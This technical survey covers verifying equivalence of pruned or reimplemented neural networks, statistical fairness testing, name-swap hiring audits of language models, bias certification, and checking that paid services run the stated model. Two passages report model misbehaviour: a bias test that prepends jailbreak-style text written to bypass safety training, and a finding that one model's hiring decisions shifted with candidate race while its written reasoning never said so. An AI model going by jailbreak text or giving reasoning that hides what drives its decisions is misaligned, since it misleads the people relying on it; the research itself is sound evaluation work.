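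VeryDiff avoids this by carrying a third zonotope for the difference D between the two networks. For weighted sums it uses the same identity as ReluDiff. When both neurons in a pair are undecided and D ranges from l ≤ 0 to u ≥ 0, the difference after the ReLU lies between

λ(D − l) − max(−l, u) and λ(D − l), with λ = u / (u − l) as before.

For the lender, D is 0.1g, so the new difference lies between 0.1g − 0.1 and 0.1g, which gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 over both groups. ReluDiff's range of 0 to 0.1 is narrower, but ε-equivalence depends only on the largest absolute difference, so both tools prove the lenders equivalent for every ε above 0.1. VeryDiff also keeps its bounds as functions of g, which can help in later layers.

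If the final range is too wide, VeryDiff halves an input range and tries again, as ReluDiff does. This process is not guaranteed to eventually reach an answer in every case.

### How well VeryDiff works

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with older equivalence tools and with two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, which they ran on product networks. One benchmark used ACAS Xu networks with 5 to 30 percent of their neurons pruned and an ε of 0.05. The other used a digit classifier with 5 percent pruned and an ε of 1. For the digit classifier, each region was a set of altered images in which either every pixel could change slightly or a few pixels could take any value. Each tool had two minutes per problem.

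| Benchmark | Tool | Proved equivalent | Violations found | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (306 problems) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
| Digits (701 problems) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
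| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13 |

The speedups cover only problems that both tools solved. The speedup of 517 may be too high, because α,β-CROWN's settings for digit networks made it spend most of its time on a preliminary calculation. The number of proofs each tool completed is a better comparison.

In a separate test, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 626 cases and NeuroDiff in 531. VeryDiff was typically 43 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks and 4.5 times faster on the digit networks.

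To measure how much difference tracking contributes to this success, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without its third zonotope. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the digit problems, but only from 150 to 149 on the ACAS Xu problems, where the version without tracking was usually a little faster. Difference tracking therefore explains almost none of VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a tool can split the input space finely enough to do without difference tracking. Splitting is far less effective for digit images, which have 784 inputs.

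Tracking also helps less when the two networks' weights differ more. Teuber and colleagues pruned and retrained networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. When the absolute differences between the weights added up to less than 20, tracking made proofs more than 100 times faster in the median case, but larger differences reduced the speedup. The speedup was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for networks with two, probably because errors build up from layer to layer.

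Teuber and colleagues point out that none of the available equivalence tools fully accounts for the rounding errors that occur when a network runs. ReluDiff rounds its own calculations outward to keep them safe, but this does not cover rounding in the network being checked. When two networks differ only in how precisely they store numbers, as after quantization, such errors could be a large part of the real difference. Teuber and colleagues left these pairs out of their evaluation for this reason.

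Zhang, Song and Sun's QEBVerif (2023) is a verifier designed for quantized networks. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete, meaning it can in principle settle every question. But it doesn't work directly on pruned or retrained networks.

### Why a small difference doesn't prove the same decision

Difference tracking does not help with top-1 equivalence. On 2,400 problems with pruned and retrained digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved top-1 equivalence in 1,401 with tracking and 1,433 without it. Tracking took up time that the tool could have used to split the input space further.

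The reason is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let m₁ be the lead of one class over another in the original network, and m₂ the lead of the same class in the copy. Suppose tracking shows that the lead shrinks by at most D, so that

m₂ ≥ m₁ − D.

Top-1 equivalence requires m₂ to be at least zero whenever m₁ is. But m₁ can be zero, and the formula then allows m₂ to be as low as −D. Unless D is zero, a tool cannot prove equivalence from the size of the difference alone, however precisely it calculates that size.

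Both situations occur with the lenders. The copy's score is never higher than the original's, so the copy denies everyone the original denies. D is zero for denials, and the proof works. For approvals, D is 0.1, so an applicant who scores 0.25 with the original could score as low as 0.15 with the copy, which is below the threshold of 0.2.

The proof does work for applicants further from the threshold. If the original's score is above 0.3, the copy's must be above 0.2, so both lenders approve. In general, if m₁ is at least t and D is at most t, then m₂ cannot be negative.

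Teuber and colleagues express this gap as a confidence level, as Athavale and colleagues do for fairness. Two networks meet their requirement if the copy chooses the same class as the original whenever the original's confidence is at least κ. A confidence of at least κ in a class implies a lead over every other class of at least

t = ln(κ / (1 − κ)).

This is 0 for κ = 0.5, 2.2 for κ = 0.9 and 4.6 for κ = 0.99. The lenders satisfy the requirement for any κ above 0.525. The copy's confidence does not matter, so the guarantee relies only on the network that the developer already trusts. As with fairness, an overconfident network may need a very high κ.

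With two classes, the formula for t is exact. With more classes, some decisions with confidence below κ also have a lead of t, and VeryDiff has to cover them too. With five classes and κ = 0.9, it covers some decisions with confidence as low as 0.69. Its proofs are still valid, but it can report false counterexamples. The problem almost disappears at high confidence, because for κ = 0.99 the lowest confidence it covers is 0.96. Athavale and colleagues' approximation has the same error at every level of confidence.

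### Networks for a particle collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider produces data much faster than ordinary computers can process it, so custom chips must decide in real time which events to keep. Small neural networks could eventually do part of this work by classifying jets of particles. Pruning would make them faster, but physicists would need to know that it had not changed the decisions that matter.

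Teuber and colleagues trained four networks, each with 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden neurons, to sort jets into five classes. They made 40 copies by pruning 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retraining briefly. They tested each copy with five sizes of input region and eight confidence levels from 0.5 to 0.9999999. This gave 1,600 problems, and they allowed ten minutes for each.

VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 problems, 327 percent more than the 18 that α,β-CROWN proved. On the problems that both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was a factor of 324.5. This median is based on at most 18 problems, so the number of proofs is stronger evidence than the speedup.

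Tracking the difference was most useful at moderately high confidence. For one copy with 10 percent of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved equivalence for κ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without tracking, it ran for the full ten minutes, split the input space four times as often and covered only 19 percent of it. Tracking helped little at confidence levels very close to 1, because few inputs remained to check.

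In 1,427 of the 1,600 answered problems, VeryDiff found a real disagreement in which the original network was at least as confident as the problem required. Many of the copies were poor. For example, pruning half of the neurons in the smallest network reduced its accuracy from 75 to 37 percent, even after retraining. The results suggest that VeryDiff can separate good copies from bad ones, but only for very small networks.

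### Do general verifiers suffice?

Some researchers question whether equivalence needs its own tools. Habeeb and Prabhakar (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, 2024) transform two networks so that ε-equivalence becomes a question about which outputs a network can reach, so any tool that answers such questions can check equivalence. They compared several of these tools with other methods and identified the ones that suit the task. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, by Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, uses a similar reduction for two networks that control the same physical system.

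Teuber and colleagues see the 2024 paper as a challenge to the view that product networks are inefficient. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's method because, they say, it relies on product networks and α,β-CROWN, and Teuber and colleagues tested that combination themselves. They consider their results conclusive for networks with similar weights.

VeryDiff had better results, but the test conditions favored it. Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor thread and adjusted α,β-CROWN's settings accordingly. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 instances of isomorphic_acasxu, which probably compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks. General verifiers may therefore be good enough for networks with few inputs, where difference tracking adds little.

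The case for a specialized tool is much stronger when a network has hundreds of inputs and the copy's weights are close to the original's. It is weak for top-1 equivalence without a confidence threshold, where tracking differences doesn't help, and for finding disagreements between digit classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 110 and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues attribute α,β-CROWN's higher count to its adversarial attacks. A developer could sensibly run an attack first and use a specialized verifier only if the attack fails. Teuber and colleagues also suggest adding difference tracking to general verifiers, so that developers wouldn't have to choose between the two kinds of tool.

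### Two programs for one large model

The largest network in VeryDiff's evaluation has about 3,000 hidden neurons, while language models have billions of weights. For large models, researchers can still prove the narrower claim that two programs using the same weights compute the same function.

This question comes up because developers often publish a model in one software library and run it in another. Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference versions of many models, and vLLM provides versions that run faster. Programmers write the two versions separately, and a mistake may make the outputs slightly wrong without causing a crash or error message.

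Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present a tool called Emerge that compares such programs. It represents each program as a computation graph, in which every node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication, and then works as follows:

1. It runs both programs on the same input and records the result of every operation.
2. It matches the inputs and weights of the two graphs. If one program stores a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, Emerge detects this and takes it into account.
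3. It groups together operations that must give the same result because they do the same thing to matching inputs.
4. It looks for operations in different groups whose recorded results agree to within a small tolerance. If no known rule explains the agreement, it writes a new one in terms of inputs that both operations share.
5. It checks the new rule. If the rule passes, Emerge merges the two groups, applies step 3 to everything that depends on them, and continues.

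The programs count as equivalent once their final outputs are in the same group. Otherwise, Emerge reports the earliest mismatch it cannot explain.

In GPT-2, for example, one program cuts a table into pieces of 512 columns each, and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. These operations are the same only if the table has 1,536 columns. Emerge uses recorded results to propose the rule that they are equivalent under this condition, and a constraint solver then proves the rule for all tables of that width. The proof does not depend on the numbers in the table, so Emerge can handle models far too large for a tool that calculates ranges.

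A solver cannot check every rule. vLLM combines the steps of attention, the operation that relates the words in a text to one another, into a single piece of optimized code that Emerge can't inspect, so Emerge tests rules about such code on random inputs. For five pairs of correct programs, it used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64, and the other 22 passed random tests. Most attention rules are in the second group, so Emerge's verdict on a whole model probably rests partly on proof and partly on random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong conclusion, but acknowledge that this could happen.

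Emerge found all five pairs equivalent. It took 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model and just under six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. Zhan and colleagues have not tried it on models with 200 billion weights or more.

In a test on programs with 13 known bugs, Emerge detected 10 and traced six of them to the exact operation at fault. TTrace, which compares the intermediate results of two programs, detected seven and traced none exactly. Emerge missed two bugs because its inputs never triggered the faulty part of the program, and a third because that bug involved how the program loaded its weights.

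Emerge also revealed eight previously unreported bugs, and the libraries' developers confirmed all of them. In both libraries, some versions of GPT-2's attention code ignored a setting that controls how the model scales its attention scores. vLLM also left out an adjustment that the first Qwen model needs for long texts, so tests using only short texts would not have revealed the bug.

Zhan and colleagues describe other tools that check whether a model still computes the same function when its work is divided among many processors. TrainVerify does this for training, while Entangle and Scalify apply hand-written rules. Such rules are hard to prepare for two separately written libraries, so Emerge generates its own.

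### Same function or similar weights

Emerge checks whether two programs, assumed to have the same weights, use them in the same way, while VeryDiff assumes that the programs are correct and examines how much a change in the weights can alter the output. A finding of equivalence from Emerge therefore does not show whether a pruned or quantized model behaves like the original.

It could even be misleading if the weights had changed slightly. By default, Emerge treats recorded values as matching if they agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. This allows for harmless rounding differences between libraries, but Emerge might also accept lightly rounded weights as the originals. Small changes to many weights can add up, and unlike VeryDiff, Emerge does not calculate a limit on their combined effect.

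Suppose a company quantizes a language model and also moves it from Transformers to vLLM. If some answers change, either step could be the cause. The company could use Emerge to compare the two programs while both run the original weights, which would show whether the move introduced a bug. It could then run the original and quantized weights in the same program and count how many answers change. That count would estimate the effect of quantization from a sample of questions, since none of the verifiers described here could prove a limit on that effect for a model of this size.

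## Estimating bias from random samples

A lender's approval rate for a group depends on who applies as well as on the network, so a tester has to estimate it by drawing applicants from that group at random and counting how many the network approves. A search for discriminatory pairs or a certified share of the input space cannot measure this rate, because neither accounts for how common each kind of applicant is.

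Demographic parity takes two estimates, one approval rate for each group. Equalized odds takes four, because it compares the groups separately among people who would repay and people who would not. A concentration bound limits how far such estimates are likely to be from the truth. If p is the true rate and p̂ is the rate among n random people, Hoeffding's inequality states that

Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

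Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the toy lender approves 30 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1. A tester who does not know these rates wants 95 percent confidence that both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth. Each estimate may then miss with a probability of 0.025, which requires

n = ln(2 / 0.025) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 21,900

people per group. If the estimates come out at 0.30 and 0.40, group 0's rate is at most 0.31 and group 1's is at least 0.39. The ratio is then at most 0.795, which is barely enough to show that the lender breaks the four-fifths rule.

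The formula does not include the number of neurons, so the same sample size is enough for a network of any size. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many people. Testing equalized odds also takes more people than testing parity, because it requires four estimates, each needing about 25,400 people for the same margin and overall confidence. If one applicant in ten would default, the tester has to draw about 254,000 applicants per group to get enough defaulters.

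### VeriFair

Hoeffding's inequality requires the tester to fix n in advance, but the right n depends on how close the network is to the limit, which the tester does not yet know. Checking the estimates after every sample and stopping once the answer looks clear would not be valid, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, solve this with a bound that holds no matter when the tester stops:

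ε(δ, n) = √( [0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ)] / n ),

where δ is the allowed probability of error for one rate. Their tool, VeriFair, needs only to run the classifier and to draw random people from a population model, which is a program that generates applicants. To check the four-fifths rule, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a person from each group, run the classifier on both and update the two approval rates.
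2. Calculate the margin ε for the samples so far, giving each rate half of the total allowed error.
3. Use the two margins to find the range in which the ratio of the rates must lie.
4. Answer "fair" if the whole range is at least 0.8 and "unfair" if the whole range is below 0.8. Otherwise, continue.

The toy lender's true ratio is 0.75. VeriFair can classify it as unfair once ε has fallen to about 0.011, because (0.3 + 0.011) / (0.4 − 0.011) is about 0.8. By the formula, this takes about 54,000 people per group at 95 percent confidence. A tester who knew beforehand that a margin of 0.011 would be enough could use Hoeffding's inequality and stop at about 17,700 per group, so being able to stop at any time roughly triples the sample.

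Unlike a sound verifier's proof, VeriFair's answer can be wrong, but making the chance of error δ very small takes relatively few extra samples because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Bastani and colleagues tested a network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. They used two other networks as population models, one to generate dog sketches in the style of people in the United States and the other in the style of people elsewhere. The classifier and a population model together have about 16 million parameters. The requirement was equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people who deserve a positive decision. In this test, the classifier had to recognize dogs in the foreign-style sketches at least 85 percent as often as in the American-style ones.

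The network failed the test because its true ratio was about 0.59. VeriFair reached this result in five minutes with a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, and in ten minutes, using 28,000 samples, with a 1 in 10 billion chance. But when Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours. Sampling cannot settle a case where the true ratio exactly equals the required ratio, no matter how many samples are used.

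FairSquare, an older tool, calculates the rates by numerical integration and never gives a wrong answer, but it scales badly. On 39 small problems, in which the largest neural networks had two hidden neurons, it failed to solve four within the 15-minute limit for each problem. VeriFair solved each of the 39 in under 200 seconds.

VeriFair's verdict applies to the population model, so it can be wrong about real applicants if the model misrepresents them. Bastani and colleagues point out that the tool can instead use real decisions as applicants arrive, although an unfair network would then affect some people before the tool detected the bias. VeriFair is also slow for rare groups, because it samples the whole population and discards everyone outside the group.

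### What flip tests miss

Measuring rates can reveal unequal outcomes even in a network that never receives the protected attribute, such as the toy lender with g removed. A flip test cannot detect this inequality because it only checks whether changing the attribute changes the decision.

Bastani and colleagues give an example of a hiring rule that makes an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. In their population model, men have 15 years of experience on average and women have 10, with a standard deviation of 5 years for both, while college rankings are the same. Under these assumptions, the rule makes offers to 97.8 percent of men and 84.5 percent of women. Experience is a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute, which here is gender.

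Whether this is unfair depends on whether experience is a good reason to hire someone, and on why women have less of it. Rates alone cannot answer either question. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that testers model what causes what. Their requirement is that a person should get the same decision in the actual world and in one where that person had belonged to a different group. If A is the protected attribute and X is everything else the tester observes, then

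Pr(approve, had A been a | X = x, A = a) = Pr(approve, had A been a′ | X = x, A = a).

Unlike a flip test, this changes everything that the protected attribute influences. Suppose a woman from the 25th-ranked college has four years of experience, so the rule rejects her. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Assume a causal model, such as: experience = 10 + 5 (for men only) + u, where u stands for everything unrelated to gender.
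2. Work out u from the facts. Here, it is 4 − 10 = −6.
3. Change the gender and recalculate. As a man, she would have had 15 − 6 = 9 years of experience and received an offer.

The rule is therefore counterfactually unfair to her, as it is to 13 percent of women. However, this result depends on step 1. The same population figures also fit a model in which a woman's experience is unrelated to how much she would have had as a man. In that model, a woman with 12 years of experience, whom the first model always treats as safe, would have had a 2 percent chance of rejection as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that a tester has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider before the definition means anything. Supporters regard the need to make such choices as a strength. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018)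 argues that a causal model makes explicit the assumptions that other definitions leave unstated.

Some causal definitions also let the tester decide which influences are acceptable. VeriFair can check path-specific fairness, which allows gender to affect a decision only through a chosen factor. Bastani and colleagues chose years of education as the factor for three small classifiers, and VeriFair found each one fair in less than nine seconds. If a tester accepted experience as the factor, the hiring rule above would pass too.

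### Whether race and sex are separable inputs

A deeper objection is that no causal model can isolate sex or race. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination, and a second path that runs from sex to choice of department and then to admission. Calculating the two effects separately requires modularity, the assumption that one arrow could change while everything else stayed the same.

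Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. In their view, the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex is as a social category, not a separate effect of it. Similarly, they argue, attending Mass is part of what makes someone Catholic rather than an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the meaning of "Catholic" would change, so it makes no sense to hold the category fixed while altering the practice. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which treatment of it is wrong. They extend their criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names.

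One reply is that a decision-maker responds to perceived race, which an experimenter can change by changing a name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) defends the stronger claim that race itself can be a cause. It treats race as a high-level summary of more specific features, much as temperature summarizes the motion of molecules. A researcher has to state which features make up race, and others can then dispute that choice on moral or factual grounds.

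The objection weakens counterfactual fairness more than it weakens flip tests. Working out what the rejected woman's career would have been like as a man requires a theory of how gender shapes careers. A flip test on tabular data only requires changing one number and running the network again, and the result is a fact about the network regardless of what race or sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and to observe the decision. They dispute that such a test isolates the effect of religion. A flip test can therefore provide good evidence that a network uses a protected attribute, but passing one is poor evidence that the network's decisions are fair.

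### Changing the name on a résumé

A language model's prompt has no separate field for race or sex, so a tester changes a name, a pronoun or a description instead. This changes more than the attribute being tested, because a name can suggest a person's class, age or region as well as race.

In the largest recent audit to use this method, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each of 14 models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model.

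The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, output yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 2.12 percent of all pairs, somewhat larger than the 1.6 percentage point gap that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

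| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in points (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | −0.67 |

Llama-3.1-8B treated the two candidates differently in 15 percent of pairs, but most of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the gap. Flips in compressed models can cancel out in accuracy in the same way.

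Using pairs makes the estimate of the gap much more precise. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group's rate separately would give a margin of ±1.9 points, almost as large as the gap. The reported interval is narrower partly because most pairs get matching decisions, so differences between jobs and qualifications drop out, and partly because the method estimates the error from the data instead of allowing for the worst case.

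GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved models closer to neutrality. This is a reasonable guess, but the study included only one model from before 2024 and did not directly test the effect of training.

### How the rest of the prompt changes the result

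Gao and colleagues varied the jobs and the candidates but used the same instructions throughout, and described each job only by its title, company, location and date. Their narrow confidence intervals therefore do not account for the effect of changing the prompt. An experiment a year earlier suggests that a different prompt could change the results substantially.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen real résumés from information technology workers, changing the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture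 from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap rose to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for Mistral Small 24B it rose from 2 points to 11. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and the largest gap under a single instruction was 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Meta's description mentions people from all backgrounds, but removing every such phrase left the gap about the same. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

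The models also responded to proxies. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or location, so this alone does not show that race was the reason. Stronger evidence comes from a change inside the open models. The researchers used a separate set of artificial examples to find a direction u in a model's internal values that distinguishes Black from White people. They then replaced each list of internal values v with

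v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. This makes every candidate look neutral along that direction. They did the same for gender. The change cut the gap to under 2.5 points in every setting, including the one with colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. It cost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

The wording of a job posting may reverse the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that postings with assertive, competitive language lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect size of 0.31. Cooperative language partly reversed this. Wording that subtly signals who is unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. On this scale, 0 means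 no difference and 1 means that one group always scores higher. The models, prompts and signals of identity all differ from those in the other two studies, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite result. Explicit labels, such as a candidate's race, had the strongest influence, and an audit that uses only names would miss this effect.

Employers who want to know how a model will treat their applicants should therefore test it with the prompts and job postings they actually use. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that even their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

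### When a paraphrase changes as many answers

A single discriminatory pair shows that the protected attribute affects the output of a network trained on tabular data, but it may show very little about a language model, because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1 percent. The difference is not statistically significant.

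Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every flip test with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because rewording more of a prompt can change more answers. Rewording 5 percent of a set of medical prompts changed about 6 percent of answers to one question, and rewording 60 percent changed 14 percent. They used this comparison to repeat a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and to style of writing. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, all for one model's response to colorful language and none for gender. They also applied the comparison to DiscrimEval, a set of questions about decisions such as loans and visas, and none of 14 demographic differences could be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

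The method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of one model's answers and 96 percent of another's. They also asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor", ln(p / (1 − p)), by about 0.5. This bias was consistent but rarely changed the answer, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, so counting changed answers would barely have revealed the bias.

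The negative results should be read with some caution. The repeated medical study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed a small effect. A paraphrase can also shift the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be. The more sensitive measures require the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

The paraphrase problem is less serious for the hiring audit, because Gao and colleagues measured the direction of the changes as well as their number. If changing a name only added noise, GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 differing pairs would split about evenly instead of 953 to 443. But noise could account for many of the individual pairs. The study did not include a comparison between two White names, which would show how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to race.

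### Certificates for written answers

Many uses of language models produce text instead of a yes or no, so a tester also needs a way to decide whether two answers differ unfairly. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, combine such a judgment with a statistical bound. Their tool, LLMCert-B, works as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession.
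2. Draw a random piece of text and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. Run the model on each prompt and pass the answers to a bias detector, a program that labels them biased or unbiased as a set.
4. Repeat this 50 times, and calculate a range for the probability that the answers are unbiased.

The last step uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds every probability that is reasonably consistent with the count. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower bound of the 95 percent range is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93. No model can get a better certificate from 50 samples. A lower bound of 0.99 would take about 370 samples with no biased results.

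Chaudhary and colleagues certified nine models on 250 sets of prompts about gender and 48 about race. They drew the added text from several distributions, including one of random words and fragments and another of variations on text people wrote to bypass models' safety training. The table shows the average range for six of the models.

| Model | Gender, random text | Gender, adversarial text | Race, random text | Race, adversarial text |
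|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.93–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.71–0.92 | 0.92–1.00 |

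The models are almost indistinguishable on gender with random text, but with adversarial text Mistral 7B's range falls below one half while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changes. Adversarial text is not always harder, since Vicuna 13B did worse on race with random text. Each certificate therefore applies to one model and one distribution of prompts, and neither distribution here resembles what ordinary users type. All nine models are also at least two years old.

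The statistics do not account for errors by the bias detector, which agreed with human judges on gender in only 76 percent of cases. A range of 0.93 to 1.00 therefore limits how often the detector will find bias, not how often a person would. The detector also counts a refusal to answer as unbiased, which helps explain some of the high scores. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language models, includes the same test and also relies on an external program to judge bias.

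Different answers are not always unfair, so Chaudhary and colleagues exclude prompts for which the right answer depends on the group, such as a question about preparing to become a parent. Sorting prompts this way takes judgment. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides about 2,500 pairs that a language model labelled for this purpose, following rules developed with experts. The study also trains models on such pairs, equalizing the average reward a model gets for its answers to the two prompts.

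A developer who has compressed a model can test more narrowly whether compression made its bias worse. *QuantiBias* (2026) compares a quantized model's written answers with those of the original, so a quantized model that is as biased as the original can pass. In one of its tests, the models write advice, stories and posts about social groups in eight languages. In another, they continue an article that opens with a stereotype. Two language models from different companies judge the answers, and people check a sample of the judgments. The quantized model fails if it endorses stereotypes at least 3 percentage points more often than the original and the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase lies above zero. It also fails if, among answers that continue the article, the share that rebuts the stereotype falls by as much.

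## Checking whether a deployed service runs the stated model

A developer who compresses a model can run both versions and compare them, but a customer who pays to use a model over the internet usually sees only the text that comes back. The provider might run a quantized copy to save money, add hidden instructions to every request, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a customer can compare a seller's answers with those of the original weights. Outsiders can't download the weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they can only compare a service's answers with its own past answers or with another seller's.

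### Why the same weights give different answers

Sending the same question to both and checking for identical answers doesn't work, because language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, and T is a setting known as temperature, then

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so its answers should be repeatable.

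Identical requests to the same model often get different answers, even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces most of the variation to changing batch sizes. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After it removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

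Providers also use different chips and software. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight models on their own computers and compared the outputs with those of commercial services on 100 prompts, always taking the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. Testers therefore check whether the service and the original weights give each possible answer equally often, which is a looser requirement.

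### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this question into a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original weights give answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x), for every prompt x in the test and every answer y.

The test works as follows:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both sources, with the same temperature and length limit.
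2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count, k(y, y′), is the string kernel.
3. Calculate the distance between the sources:

   distance = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the service) − 2 × (average k between them).

4. Repeat the calculation many times with two samples that both come from the reference. Reject the null hypothesis if the service's distance is larger than at least 95 percent of these.

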